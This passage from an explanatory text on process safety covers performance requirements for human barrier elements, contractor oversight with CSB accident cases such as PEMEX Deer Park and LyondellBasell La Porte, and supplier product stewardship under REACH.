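If the skip rate stays high, the depot can replace the rule with a permissive that keeps the inlet valve shut until the colleague has entered a reading that agrees with the operator's. If people bypassed the permissive in one transfer in 100, and the colleague still missed one error in ten, the check would fail in about 11 per cent of cases instead of 28. That assumes the colleague really measures the tank, because the permissive would accept any matching number, measured or not. A permissive with its own level sensor avoids this problem.

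People may bypass that device too, especially if it often blocks transfers for no good reason. HSE lists frequent false alarms and slow equipment among the design features that encourage violations. The depot should therefore record every bypass and include the bypass rate in the device's PFD.

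## Setting requirements for people and tasks that can be checked

The depot's automatic shut-off has a target probability of failure on demand (PFD) and is tested every year. The colleague who checks the free space has only an instruction, and no one knows how well the check works unless someone watches it being done. Norwegian offshore regulation is the most developed attempt to treat equipment and people alike. It requires companies to specify what a person must do in an emergency, as they would for a valve, and then verify that the person can do it.

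### Barriers under Section 5

Section 5 of Norway's Management Regulations requires petroleum facilities, both offshore and onshore, to have barriers that can detect the conditions leading to an accident, stop the accident from developing, and limit the harm. If a company needs several barriers, they must be sufficiently independent of each other. Staff must know what each barrier is for and what performance the company requires of it, and the company must know which barriers are impaired or out of action.

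The regulator, then called the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA) and now Havtil, explained these rules in a 2017 memorandum, *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry*, which adds no new requirements. PSA updated its earlier guidance because audits had found that companies concentrated on equipment and paid much less attention to what people contribute.

PSA treats a barrier as something that deals with a situation that has already gone wrong, while measures that keep normal operation safe fall under a different section of the regulations. LOPA similarly separates preventing an initiating event from stopping the scenario afterwards. The depot's free-space rule would therefore not be a barrier, but answering the high-level alarm would be part of one.

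Havtil's guidelines to Section 5 describe three kinds of barrier element:

- **Technical:** equipment and systems
- **Organisational:** people with defined roles and specific competence
- **Operational:** the actions those people must perform

PSA condenses this into the question "who does what with which equipment".

### Requirements for manual pressure relief

When detectors on a platform sense gas, the control system shuts down production and disconnects possible ignition sources. Pressurized gas still in the pipework keeps feeding the leak. A control room operator can then open valves that send the gas to the flare. PSA uses this example to show how the three kinds of element work together. A platform might set the following requirements for them.

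| Element | Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical: panel, relief valves, flare system | Each valve fails to open on fewer than 1 in 200 demands | Test results for all comparable valves over several years |
| Organisational: control room operator | Has shown in a simulator that they can recognise a leak that needs pressure relief, and has a trained substitute on every shift | Assessment records and tonight's rota |
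| Operational: deciding to relieve the pressure and pressing the button | Starts within two minutes of two detectors confirming gas | Timed drills and the control system's log of real alarms |

The valve's failure rate and the two-minute limit come from examples in Hauge and Øien (2016), *Guidance for barrier management in the petroleum industry*, which the Norwegian research institute SINTEF published. In that example, the two-minute limit applied to a manual emergency shutdown. The company running a real platform would work out its own limit, normally from the most serious leak the platform has to handle.

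The human requirements affect the result more than the valve's does. Suppose the operator fails on 5 per cent of demands, which is Bridges and Clark's estimate for the best conditions, and the valve fails on 0.5 per cent. Leaving out the other equipment, the probability that pressure relief fails is:

1 − (0.95 × 0.995) = 0.055

A valve ten times as reliable would lower this only to 0.050. If the panel had no trained operator 5 per cent of the time, the figure would rise to 0.102, which is just too high for an operator's response to earn credit in LOPA.

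Hauge and Øien separate an element's test record from its current condition. A year of good drills doesn't help if tonight's operator is ill and nobody can take over. Likewise, one successful test shows little about whether a valve meets its target. PSA suggests verifying human elements through drills and tabletop exercises, and wants companies to record and evaluate real alarms. Unlike many drills, real alarms also test whether the operator notices the signal.

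Meeting a requirement does not by itself earn credit. If the gas cloud became dangerous after three minutes, an operator who always acted within two would satisfy the table, but Bridges and colleagues would still refuse the credit because they want more than five minutes to be available for a control-room response.

Breaking barriers down in this way also shows which ones depend on the same person. Hauge and Øien find that a few roles, especially the control room operator, usually have tasks in many barrier functions. The same operator might have to relieve the pressure, shut down equipment by hand and sound the general alarm, so an analyst could not treat these three tasks as independent.

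### Dividing the task between people and equipment

A requirement to "respond to a gas leak" doesn't specify how much of the response is the operator's job. *Redusere risiko for feilhandlinger ved håndtering av maritime hendelser* (Chedi Choudary, Davidsen and colleagues, 2025), a report for Havtil on reducing errors in maritime incidents, splits every barrier function into four steps: detect, understand, decide and act. Either equipment or a person can do each step, which gives 16 possible combinations.

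If two detectors sense a gas leak, software may classify it as significant, and the operator then only has to decide how to respond and act. On an older platform, the operator may also have to work out whether the alarm is real, which takes more time and different training.

The report's examples show how hard it is to write requirements for people. They cover loss of stability and loss of position, and they list the operator's task at each of the four steps. But the competence requirement is the same for task after task: relevant education, courses and certification. The table has no column for response time. Chedi Choudary and colleagues intended the examples as generic ones for each facility to adapt. If a facility copied them unchanged, an auditor could confirm that the operator had the right certificates, but not that the operator could correct a list. PSA warns that attending a course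 is not always enough and that companies must also assess the competence people achieve.

### Whether a procedure is part of the barrier

PSA regards the action as the barrier element, not the procedure, although a procedure may help to describe what a barrier needs. It classes the quality and availability of procedures as performance-influencing factors, along with conditions such as noise, workload and fatigue. PSA wants to keep the definition of a barrier narrow because many people in the industry use the word for anything that might help to prevent an accident, which makes it difficult to set verifiable requirements.

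Hauge and Øien take a different view. They regard a task as something the barrier has to achieve, and reserve the word "element" for the means of achieving it. Those means can include a written procedure, but only if people need it "there and then" to do the task. They sort safety-critical procedures into five categories:

1. People need it immediately after a failure, and cannot reasonably be expected to memorise it.
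2. People need it to prevent a failure, and cannot reasonably be expected to memorise it, but there is no urgency.
3. It may help, but competent people can act without it.
4. It is a reference document that nobody is meant to consult during the action.
5. It is missing, or nobody has classified it yet.

Only the first two categories count as operational barrier elements. Hauge and Øien's examples include the procedure for clearing gas from a ballast tank and a checklist for starting up subsea wells without overpressure. An operator needs no document to press the pressure relief button, so under their scheme this function might have no operational element. The two-minute limit would become a requirement on the operator, who is the organisational element.

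The choice affects what an auditor checks. Under PSA's definitions, the auditor checks the operator's action, including whether the operator started pressure relief on the right signal and in time. Strictly, companies have to set performance requirements only for barrier elements, so an out-of-date procedure might not breach any. Experienced operators could pass every drill while the procedure still described a valve that was no longer on the platform, and a new operator might rely on that procedure.

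Under SINTEF's definitions, the auditor can also check the document, which must be correct, up to date and available where people will use it. A password that delays access could count as a fault. These checks are quick, but they don't show that anyone follows the procedure. Hauge and Øien also set requirements for the people, so their scheme works only if the company verifies both the document and the people.

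Neither definition gives a written procedure its own PFD in a LOPA, but SINTEF's list of barrier elements includes procedures, so an analyst might mistake one for a separate layer. PSA's definition is therefore safer for deciding credit. SINTEF's categories are useful for deciding which documents need the strictest control.

British terminology is also unsettled. The official code of practice for offshore fire and explosion rules allows a performance standard for "a system, item of equipment, person or procedure". The Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors classes procedures as organisational elements, because the organisation uses them to prescribe how people should work.

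### Six characteristics of a human performance standard

In 2016, the same institute published six characteristics of a good performance standard for people. Three HSE inspectors recommend that offshore companies judge their barriers against these characteristics (Bunn, Dunford and Marshall, 2025, *Understanding and managing the non-technical elements of the major accident barrier model*). The examples below apply the six to manual pressure relief.

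| The standard should state | Example |
|---|---|
| The threat, the situation and the goal | Reduce the pressure in the leaking section after two detectors confirm gas |
| Who detects, decides, acts and supports | The control room operator does the first three, and a field operator reports what is happening on site |
| The competence each person needs | The operator can identify the leaking section from the detector display |
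| When the action must start and finish | It starts within two minutes, and the pressure is down within 15 |
| What counts as success, with tolerances | The valves for the correct section open fully, and the pressure falls at the expected rate |
| How people will carry out the operations most critical to the barrier | Someone trained in pressure relief stays at the panel throughout every shift |

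Companies can get most of this information from safety-critical task analysis, a method that many already use for other purposes. A team identifies the tasks that could start or worsen a major accident if done wrongly, and breaks each one into steps. For every step, the team lists the likely errors, what makes them more likely, and the controls already in place. The team should include people who do the job.

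For pressure relief, the team might find that operators hesitate because they suspect a false alarm. The standard can then name two confirmed detectors as the signal to act, so the operator doesn't have to judge a single reading. The team might also find that the buttons for neighbouring sections look alike. The standard must then define success as falling pressure in the correct section, and the company should consider changing the panel. Timing each step shows whether two minutes is realistic.

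A completed standard defines success but does not include a failure probability, so the company still needs drills and alarm records to find out how often people succeed.

### What inspectors find

Bunn and colleagues report that British offshore operators generally lack performance standards for the tasks their barriers depend on. Most operators' management systems do not explain how to design such a standard, what to include or how to check it. Most operators label some procedures as safety critical but rarely link the label to a performance standard. They do somewhat better at setting standards for roles than for tasks because they already have systems for managing competence.

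A few British operators, including some that have worked in Norway, recognise operational elements, but the inspectors found their arrangements for managing and checking these elements underdeveloped. Outside consultants often lead task analysis as a separate programme, so its results may never reach the people who manage the barriers. Bunn and colleagues also criticise their own organisation for having had no structured way of inspecting these standards.

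The paper gives no counts of operators or inspections, so its "most" is the judgement of experienced inspectors, not a measured proportion. It concludes that an element without a performance standard is only a general safeguard. An analyst has even less reason to give such an element credit, because nobody has defined what counts as working.

Bunn and colleagues found similar gaps in Norwegian inspection reports. Companies had not developed standards for operational elements, or had made too little progress with them, and some provided too little training. These companies work under regulations that name operational elements, so a legal requirement has not been enough to close the gaps. The inspectors suspect that companies lack a workable method. Chedi Choudary and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the weaknesses Havtil finds in maritime barriers, where facilities have had trouble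 defining functions, setting acceptance criteria and verifying performance.

Recent audits show that the problems can persist after a regulator has pointed them out. In June 2024, Havtil's *AoC audit Macro Offshore Haven barrier management* identified breaches of the regulations at the offshore facility Haven, including in its barriers and its use of procedures. In November 2025, Havtil's *Macro Offshore Haven emergency preparedness management* identified breaches in training and drills as well. Havtil returned on 2 December 2025 to check whether the company had corrected earlier faults in its management of barriers and maintenance. *Macro Offshore Haven maintenance management* reports new breaches in both areas, and another in how the company handled breaches. Havtil did not specify whether the barrier faults concerned equipment, people or tasks.

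Not every audit ends this way. In June 2026, Havtil audited a new gas project, covering barrier management among other subjects. Its report, *Harbour Energy Dvalin North completion and start up*, records one breach, in the handling of non-conformities. Havtil chooses its audits according to risk, so the results cannot show how common barrier faults are across the industry.

A company can also meet a requirement that tests the wrong thing. According to Havtil's annual report, *Årsrapport 2025*, crews often need lifeboats because gas, smoke or heat has made helicopter evacuation impossible, yet current training seldom reflects those conditions. A company could hold every lifeboat drill on schedule and still not know whether its crew could launch a boat in smoke. The requirement should therefore specify the conditions of the drill as well as its frequency.

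The barrier management annex to NORSOK N-005, a Norwegian industry standard, is stricter. According to Havtil's *Barrier Management of Marine Incidents*, a set of slides on the annex, companies must design barriers so that no single technical or operator failure affects their overall function. Manual pressure relief that depended on one operator would not meet this requirement. The platform would need a second person who could start the pressure relief independently, or a system that opened the valves automatically if the operator had not acted in time.

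## Relying on a contractor's procedures

The depot's analysis assumes that technicians put the automatic shut-off back into service after its annual test. Many sites hire a contractor for this work. The depot knows what is in the tank and what will happen if the shut-off fails, but the contractor chooses, trains and supervises the technicians. Each firm may assume that the other has checked whether the technicians know this particular shut-off.

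### Injuries among contract workers

In October 1989, an explosion at the Phillips 66 chemical complex in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. A contractor's crew had been clearing a blocked pipe on a reactor. OSHA then commissioned the John Gray Institute at Lamar University to study safety in the industry. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Improved Contractor Safety Training Urged* (1991), the institute surveyed 600 direct employees and 600 contract workers about their injuries in 1989.

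| Injury that led to | Direct employees | Contract workers |
|---|---|---|
| First aid at work | 16% | 20% |
| Treatment by a doctor | 9% | 15% |
| Lost time or light duty | 7% | 10% |

With samples of this size, only the gap in injuries that needed a doctor is clearly too large to be chance. Contract workers also did more of the dangerous jobs, such as renovation and turnarounds (planned shutdowns for maintenance). They had less safety training, and 45 per cent had five years' experience or less, compared with 16 per cent of direct employees. The survey can't separate the effect of working for a contractor from the effects of inexperience and riskier work, but it does give an analyst a reason not to apply an error rate from the site's own staff to a contractor's crew.

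The industry disputed the study's findings (Oil & Gas Journal, *Petrochem Health, Safety Training at Issue*, 1991). An earlier study by the same institute had taken no firm position on whether contract labour made plants less safe (Oil & Gas Journal, *Contradictions Seen in OSHA's Safety Study*, 1990). Official statistics could not settle the dispute. In *Managing Workplace Safety and Health in the Petrochemical Industry*, Frazier (1991) told Congress that the industry's injury rate left out contract workers because their employers reported the injuries under other industries, such as construction.

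These figures predate OSHA's rules on contractors, so we can't tell from them whether the rules helped. They also measure injuries to workers, and a firm whose workers are rarely injured can still make a process-safety error, such as opening the wrong pipe.

### The duties of host and contractor

Paragraph (h) of OSHA's 1992 rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119), divides duties between the plant operator and the contractor. It covers maintenance, repair, turnarounds, major renovation and specialty work on or beside a hazardous process, but not services such as cleaning offices. The rule exempts most flammable liquids in unpressurised tanks, so it might not apply to a similar depot in the US.

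| The host must | The contractor must |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the contractor's safety performance and programmes when choosing a firm | Train each worker in the practices the job requires |
| Tell the contractor about known fire, explosion and toxic hazards | Instruct each worker in those hazards and in the emergency plan |
| Explain the emergency plan to the contractor | Record the training and how it confirmed that each worker understood |
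| Control contractors' entry, presence and exit | Ensure that each worker follows the site's safety rules |
| Periodically evaluate whether the contractor is meeting its duties | Tell the host about hazards that its work creates or uncovers |
| Keep a log of contract workers' injuries | |

The rule requires the host to inform the contractor and the contractor to inform the workers. A host could therefore brief a foreman, as the rule allows, and never learn whether the crew was told. The host must also evaluate the contractor's performance, and could discover then that the crew wasn't told, but it only has to do this "periodically", so a crew might finish its job between evaluations.

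British law gives the host company less freedom to leave safety to the contractor. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect non-employees, as far as is reasonably practicable, from risks arising from their business. In 1996 the House of Lords upheld the conviction of the chemical company Associated Octel after a flash fire burned a contractor's employee who was repairing a tank on its site. The judges held that repairs by an independent contractor could be part of the host's business.

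Major-hazard sites must also take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. Where those measures rely on people, HSE expects companies to treat human reliability as rigorously as engineering (*Human Factors Delivery Guide*, 2022). A site that relies on a contractor's crew would therefore need evidence of that crew's reliability, much as it needs test results for a valve. When offshore companies buy in human factors expertise, HSE wants them to keep "intelligent customer capability", which means knowing enough to specify the work and judge the result. The same capability makes sense for sites that contract out maintenance.

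American host plants may have a legal reason to limit their involvement with contractors' workers. A 1995 study by the economist James Rebitzer, as summarised by the Upjohn Institute, an employment research organisation, found that petrochemical plant managers left most training to contractors to avoid liability. After an accident, lawyers often tried to prove that the host was the workers' real employer. The study also found that contractors gave poorer safety training than the host plants did.

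### PEMEX Deer Park, October 2024

*Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release at PEMEX Deer Park Refinery* (2026), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes a job in a unit with two identical sets of equipment, one shut down and the other running. Workers from the contractor Repcon had to remove 15 blinds (metal plates that seal off a pipe at a bolted joint) from the set that was shut down.

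PEMEX relied on its own permit procedure. An operator gave Repcon's foreman a permit, a list of the blinds and a sketch, and walked the crew through the unit. The last two blinds were on pipework for gas that was about 90 per cent hydrogen sulfide, so the permit required breathing apparatus for them. The permit also contained the note "Ops present for each break", meaning an operator had to be there whenever the crew opened a pipe.

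The operator watched the crew remove 12 blinds and then left to do other work. The foreman believed he had permission to continue and that the note applied only to the first opening that morning. After a shift change, two workers went to remove one of the last two blinds. They did not see its tag, which was on a railing above them. They saw a locking device on a joint 1.5 metres away and thought it marked the blind, because such devices had marked the blinds on their previous job. The joint was on the running equipment. About 12 tonnes of gas escaped, killing one of the two workers and another contractor's employee about 75 metres downwind.

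The list, the sketch, the tag, the locked valves and the operator's presence were far from independent safeguards, though an analyst reading the paperwork could have counted each of them. The crew had spent days in a neighbouring unit that was completely shut down and thought this job was part of the same turnaround. PEMEX had told the foreman that the unit was partly running, but the crew did not know. They believed all the pipes were empty, so they saw no reason to check the locked valve or the position of the blind, either of which could have revealed the mistake.

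PEMEX had also departed from its own procedure, which required separate permits for jobs with different hazards. Someone had ticked the permit to show that nearby work had been considered, but nobody had completed the form for doing so. PEMEX already required an operator and a worker to sign tape at the exact spot where a pipe would be cut, but it had no such rule for opening joints.

The CSB recommended that PEMEX label the pipes, brief every worker who moves between shut-down and running units, and audit whether staff follow its procedures. It asked the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to write guidelines for marking equipment before anyone opens it. PEMEX had already begun requiring both the equipment's owner and the worker who will open it to sign a tag hung on the blind. The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2026) lists the briefing recommendation as open as of February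 2026.

### LyondellBasell La Porte, July 2021

At LyondellBasell's plant in La Porte, Texas, the contractor's crew had no procedure for removing a valve's actuator, the air-powered device that opened and closed it. The company planned to use the valve to isolate a leaking pipe for repair. To protect the repair crew, its isolation procedure allowed this type of valve only if someone could lock it by hand. Staff therefore decided to remove the actuator, which was itself dangerous, and chain the valve shut.

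The CSB's *Fatal Release of Acetic Acid and Methyl Iodide Mixture* (2023) found that LyondellBasell and its contractor, Turn2, both considered the actuator removal simple. Turn2 said it had a qualified night crew available, and LyondellBasell relied on that assurance. Neither company trained the crew for the task. The CSB found no records that the crew had worked on valves or actuators, although a Turn2 manager said two of its members had removed actuators before.

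LyondellBasell issued a work permit, and its operator left before the work began. The crew removed the bolts that held the actuator and also the nuts that held the valve together against the pressure inside. When they tried to lever off a remaining part, the valve came apart. About 74 tonnes of hot acetic acid mixture poured out, killing two of the three workers and seriously injuring the third.

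The permit authorised the job without specifying which bolts were safe to undo. The CSB identified four earlier accidents since 1977 in which workers had made the same mistake, so LyondellBasell could have foreseen it. The board recommended that the company write removal procedures, assess the risk before authorising such work, and have competent employees verify that contractors are qualified. It recommended that Turn2 give its workers written procedures and train them. It also asked standards bodies to require that critical bolts be marked on existing valves and that new valves be designed to prevent the error. The valve in this accident already met a newer standard that allowed workers to remove the actuator without disturbing the pressure-retaining parts, but nothing stopped them from undoing the wrong nuts.

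### What the host should check

A contract can require a contractor to send trained workers who follow the site's rules, but the host has to check whether those workers can follow the rules and whether they do.

| Step | What it verifies | What a signed contract leaves unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The firm and the crew have done this kind of job competently | Who will turn up and what they have done before |
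| Hazard information | Each worker knows what the pipes contain and which equipment is running | Whether the briefing got past the foreman |
| Permit and isolation | The permit fits this job, and the equipment is empty, depressurised and locked off | The condition of the plant today |
| Identification | The host and the worker agree on the exact part to open | Which of two identical pipes the worker will choose |
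| Supervision | A competent person is present at the critical step | Whether the crew will wait for that person |
| Evaluation | Crews work as the procedure describes | What happens when nobody from the host is there |

Hosts usually start selecting a contractor by checking injury and compensation records, because these are cheap to obtain. Philips and Waitzman (2013), in *Contractor Safety Prequalification*, distinguish this past record from a contractor's current safety practices, which cost more to examine. A small firm's record is weak evidence of how safe it is. If the average is three lost-time injuries a year per 100 workers, a ten-worker firm with that rate would have a 74 per cent chance of no lost-time injuries in a given year, and one with twice that rate would still have a 55 per cent chance. The host should therefore ask for evidence about the people doing the job, and ask again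 if the contractor brings in a subcontractor.

The host can check the hazard briefing by asking each worker to explain what is in the pipe and what to do if it leaks. The host would not have learned from a signed attendance sheet that the PEMEX crew thought the unit was shut down.

Permits can also make a crew pause. If PEMEX had withheld a separate permit for the last two blinds, the crew would have had to find an operator before starting on them. The CSB believes this would have worked much like a clear instruction to stop.

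The CCPS recommends marking the spot on the pipe and confirming during a site inspection that the person doing the work knows where it is. The host and the contractor both have to take part because either can be wrong. The CSB describes two similar accidents in 2025. At PBF Energy's refinery in Martinez, California, the tag was beside the correct location, but the contractor's crew did not know the site's tagging system. At Olin's plant in Freeport, Texas, the host's own staff had emptied and tagged the wrong equipment. Nobody had walked through the job with the contractors, and they followed the paperwork to the part that needed replacing, which still contained liquid chlorine.

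Surgeons face a similar problem when they mark where to operate. The CSB cites a study in which better checks in hospitals cut the share of cases with an identifiable risk of wrong-site surgery by 46 to 63 per cent, depending on the stage of care. This is encouraging, but the study counted risky cases rather than wrong-site operations, and a refinery may not achieve the same reduction.

To supervise a contractor, the host needs someone who knows the equipment well enough to recognise a mistake. At La Porte, an operator who had stayed during the job but did not know which nuts held the pressure might have watched the crew remove them without realising the mistake. Evaluating the contractor means observing jobs in progress and comparing them with the permits. PEMEX had set up a system for auditing permits because it had found discrepancies, but it did not follow that system.

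### Contractors in the depot's calculation

Suppose the depot hires a contractor to test its automatic shut-off, and the technicians leave it disabled after one test in 20 instead of one in 100. If nobody notices until the next annual test, the shut-off's PFD is about 0.06 and the accident frequency rises to 0.0006 a year, six times the target, whatever the contract requires. If one of the depot's own staff checks the shut-off after each test and catches nine in ten of these errors, the PFD falls to about 0.015 and the accident frequency to 0.00015 a year.

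The depot might also hire the same crew to test the high-level alarm on the same visit. Suppose the crew misunderstands the procedure and leaves both devices disabled after one visit in 100. The combined PFD of the two layers is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.011, instead of 0.001. The accident frequency becomes 0.0011 a year, 11 times the target. Separate crews would be less likely to make the same mistake, unless they learned the job from the same faulty instructions.

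With one test a year, the depot could not collect enough results of its own to confirm the contractor's error rate. It would have to rely on the contractor's records from other sites, where equipment and supervision may differ, so checking the shut-off after every test is more practical.

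## Relying on customers to follow a chemical supplier's rules

A host company can at least send someone to watch a contractor on its own site, but a supplier may never see how customers use its product, because they use it elsewhere with their own staff and equipment. Product stewardship is the chemical industry's name for a supplier's efforts to control a product's hazards after it leaves the supplier's site.

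Suppose the depot also sends fuel by tanker to 100 customers, who need enough space in their tanks for each load. The depot has several ways to influence them, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

- Send a safety data sheet, a standard document in 16 sections on a product's hazards and the precautions to take.
- Name uses it advises against, such as storing the fuel in a tank without a gauge.
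- Make measuring the free space a term of the contract.
- Require the customer's staff to complete training.
- Inspect the customer's tank before the first delivery.
- Refuse to deliver.
- Change the product, its packaging or the delivery equipment, for example by fitting a hose connection that stops the flow when a sensor in the customer's tank detects a high level.

The first four measures work only if the customer's staff act on them. A contract term, like the usage rules that AI developers attach to their models, lets the supplier claim damages or end the relationship after a breach, but only if the supplier finds out about it. An inspection gives the depot its own evidence, but only about the day of the visit. Refusing to deliver doesn't require the customer's cooperation, but the customer may buy the same fuel elsewhere.

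### Conditions of use under REACH

REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, turns some of a supplier's advice into legal duties for the customer. A company that makes or imports at least 10 tonnes a year of a hazardous substance must assess the risks of each use it intends to support. For each use, it writes an exposure scenario, which sets out the working conditions and protective measures that keep exposure under control. A scenario for spraying a coating might specify an enclosed booth, a ventilation rate, a four-hour limit per shift and a type of glove. The company attaches the scenarios to the data sheet, and each supplier passes this "extended" sheet down the supply chain to the final user.

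The user then compares the scenario with its own way of working. If the user's process falls outside the conditions, or no scenario covers its use, it has several options:

- Change the process to meet the conditions.
- Ask the supplier to assess the use and add it.
- Find another supplier whose scenario covers it.
- Switch to a different substance or process.
- Write its own chemical safety report showing that it controls the risk, and notify the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA).

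Users generally have 12 months to comply after they receive the substance's registration number. Some users, including those who use less than a tonne a year, don't have to write a report. A user whose supplier advises against a use can also choose to write a report, so the supplier's advice makes the user justify the use but does not ban it.

### What inspectors found

In 2017, ECHA's Forum, which coordinates national inspectors, tested how well this works. ECHA's *REF-5 Project Report* (2018) covers 898 inspections in 29 countries. Of the companies inspected, 18 per cent had broken at least one of the rules checked. Of 519 companies that used chemicals, 24 per cent had not received an extended data sheet. Nearly all of these had an ordinary sheet with no exposure scenarios, and 92 per cent had not asked the supplier why.

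Almost every user with exposure scenarios considered them relevant to its work. Even so, 10 per cent of 364 users were working outside the conditions, and only one of those companies had written its own safety report. Combining the two shares gives a rough idea of how often the conditions fail to govern the work:

0.24 + 0.76 × 0.10 = 0.32

That figure is too high to earn credit in a basic LOPA. It is not a true PFD, because some of these users may have been working safely by other means. Inspectors also chose companies that suited the project, so the sample doesn't represent the whole market. But a supplier claiming a PFD of 0.1 would need evidence that its own customers do much better.

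Customers also have to tell their suppliers how they use a chemical, because a manufacturer cannot set conditions for a use it does not know about. Among 258 distributors and companies that mix or repackage chemicals, 43 per cent had identified a use that their supplier's sheet did not cover, and 70 per cent of those had not told the supplier.

Some users would have struggled to find the right conditions. A third of the extended sheets contained more than ten exposure scenarios, and a few contained more than 50. Of the sheets with several scenarios, 36 per cent had no table of contents. Inspectors also complained of conditions that a user could not check, such as ventilation specified only as a percentage reduction in exposure.

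The inspections did not test whether the conditions were right. ECHA's staff separately examined 50 of the safety reports that suppliers had taken the conditions from, and found recurring faults such as wrong exposure estimates and vague protective measures. In 63 per cent of 190 cases, the supplier had copied the scenarios directly from its report, along with any faults. A customer who followed a faulty scenario exactly could still be exposed.

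Other Forum projects examined the data sheets themselves. SCHC's *ECHA Enforcement Forum Reports*, a conference poster, gives samples for the earlier projects. Textination's *ECHA* (2024) reproduces the agency's announcement of the latest project.

| Project | Sheets checked | Non-compliant | Main focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| REF-1 (results 2010) | 7,049 | 17% | Language and format |
| REF-2 (inspections 2011–12) | 4,500 | 52% | Quality of information |
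| REF-6 (results 2019) | 3,134 | 33% | Selected sections |
| REF-11 (results 2024) | Over 2,500 | 35% | Completeness, including requirements new in 2023 |

The agency believes that compliance has improved, but the projects checked different things, so the percentages cannot establish a trend. REF-2 also looked at companies' wider duties, and 67 per cent of the 1,181 companies inspected had broken at least one provision of REACH or of the EU's law on classifying and labelling chemicals, according to ECHA's *Final report of the second REACH enforcement project published*.

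Penalties were light in the 2017 project. Authorities took 665 measures against the companies at fault, and about 70 per cent of these were verbal or written advice. The authorities issued 28 fines and prosecuted nobody.

### Required training for diisocyanates

Diisocyanates, which are used to make polyurethane foams, coatings and glues, can cause asthma. Since 24 August 2023, an EU restriction has barred industrial and professional users from working with products that contain 0.1 per cent or more of them by weight unless they have completed training in safe use. Riskier tasks require more training, and users must renew it at least every five years. Suppliers must make training material available and print the requirement on the packaging, but the employer must ensure that workers complete the training and must document that they have.

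The rule is stronger than a data sheet because workers must pass a course before starting, and inspectors can ask for the certificate. But the certificate doesn't show whether a worker trained in 2023 still wears breathing protection in 2027. Inspectors plan to look at questions like this. Freyr Solutions' *ECHA announces next EU-wide REACH enforcement project focused on worker chemical safety* reports that the Forum will inspect workplaces in 2027, with diisocyanates among the subjects, and publish its results in 2028.

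A manufacturer can avoid the training requirement by reducing the diisocyanate content below 0.1 per cent. If the replacement ingredient is safer, this also protects workers who would have forgotten or ignored the training.

### Optima Belle, December 2020

Optima Belle, a chemical processor in West Virginia, stayed within the temperature limit its client had set, but the limit was far too high. CSB's *Fatal Chemical Decomposition Reaction and Explosion at Optima Belle LLC* (2023) describes a tolling job, in which one company pays another to process its material. Clearon made a disinfectant chemical with water bound into its crystals and hired Optima Belle, through the broker Richman Chemical, to remove the water by heating.

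Clearon had previously used a dryer that blew hot air through the powder at atmospheric pressure, whereas Optima Belle's dryer was a closed, rotating vessel with a steam jacket. None of the three companies had dried this chemical in such a vessel before, and the CSB found no evidence that any of them had thoroughly assessed the change.

Clearon had a 1989 paper by a previous owner of the business, with test results on how this chemical decomposes when heated. Optima Belle never received it. Clearon told the CSB that the paper would have duplicated other material, but the employee who assembled the information package probably didn't know it existed. More than a year after the explosion, he told investigators that he knew of no such tests.

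The package that did reach Optima Belle contained:

- a data sheet that gave a decomposition temperature of 240 to 250°C and stated that hazardous reactions "Will not occur"
- a product bulletin with a maximum storage temperature of 60°C, but no reason for it
- an instruction to heat the dryer to about 100 to 130°C, and never above 140°C
- warnings about excessive temperature and local heating, without figures

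Clearon later added a 1968 paper about the dried product, which behaves differently from the chemical that went into the dryer. The paper reported decomposition starting at temperatures as low as 60 to 90°C, which gave Optima Belle a reason to ask for more data, but the company did not ask.

Tests after the explosion found that the chemical starts a runaway reaction at about 81°C in a closed container. A competitor had already warned in its data sheet of self-sustaining decomposition above 80°C. The CSB compared six suppliers' data sheets for the same chemical and found that four set storage limits, of 40, 50, 52 and 60°C, and two gave none. One supplier recommended dry powder for fighting a fire, while others warned against dry chemical extinguishers.

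Optima Belle's steam could not heat the vessel above about 130°C, so the company believed that decomposition was impossible and did not check whether the vessel's 3-inch relief valve could handle it. The CSB estimated that the vessel would probably have needed a 30-inch rupture disc, which was too big to be practical. The steam limit worked as designed but gave no protection. An analyst who credited the steam limit and the relief valve as separate layers would have multiplied two figures that depended on the same mistaken belief.

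On 8 December, staff loaded about four tonnes for the first trial. Clearon had earlier suggested starting with a single one-tonne sack, but it accepted the larger batch and supplied 16 sacks. If it had delivered only one sack, Optima Belle could not have loaded four tonnes. Clearon's representatives left at about 5.30 p.m. That evening, staff stopped the vessel to investigate dark specks in the powder. Optima Belle's emergency procedure required cold water on the jacket whenever rotation stopped, but another part required staff to consult management about it. Staff did not apply the water at that point, and the temperature kept rising even though the steam was off. The vessel exploded at about 10 p.m., killing one employee and releasing chlorine. Authorities told everyone within two miles to shelter indoors for more than four hours.

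An audit of whether Optima Belle obeyed the temperature limit would have found nothing wrong. Clearon would have been more likely to find the error by taking a real part in the hazard study, where someone might have asked why a chemical that decomposes at 240°C must not be stored above 60°C. CCPS guidance already advised clients to take part in such studies, check the processor's training and audit its operations. After an explosion killed five workers at Napp Technologies in New Jersey in 1995, investigators had criticised poor communication between a client and its processor.

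The CSB recommended that Clearon set up a system to keep safety data and send it to processors, and that it correct the data sheet. It asked all three companies to define each party's role in future agreements and to include every party in the hazard analysis. It also asked Optima Belle to try new processes on a small scale first. The board repeated its long-standing call for OSHA to extend its process safety rule to more reactive chemicals, because the rule did not cover the chemical involved. Solenis, which bought Clearon in 2022, corrected the data sheet, and the CSB closed that recommendation in June 2026, five and a half years after the explosion.

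### Whether Responsible Care made a difference

Responsible Care is the chemical industry's own safety and environmental programme. It began in Canada in 1985, and the main US trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Members commit to codes of practice on subjects including pollution, process safety and product stewardship.

Studies of the programme's effects disagree. In a 2000 study, Andrew King and Michael Lenox analysed toxic releases from US plants and found that members were improving more slowly than non-members. They suggested that companies could join for their reputation and then do little, because the programme had no real sanctions. In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger similarly found that membership raised plants' pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 per cent between 1988 and 2001 compared with similar plants outside the programme.

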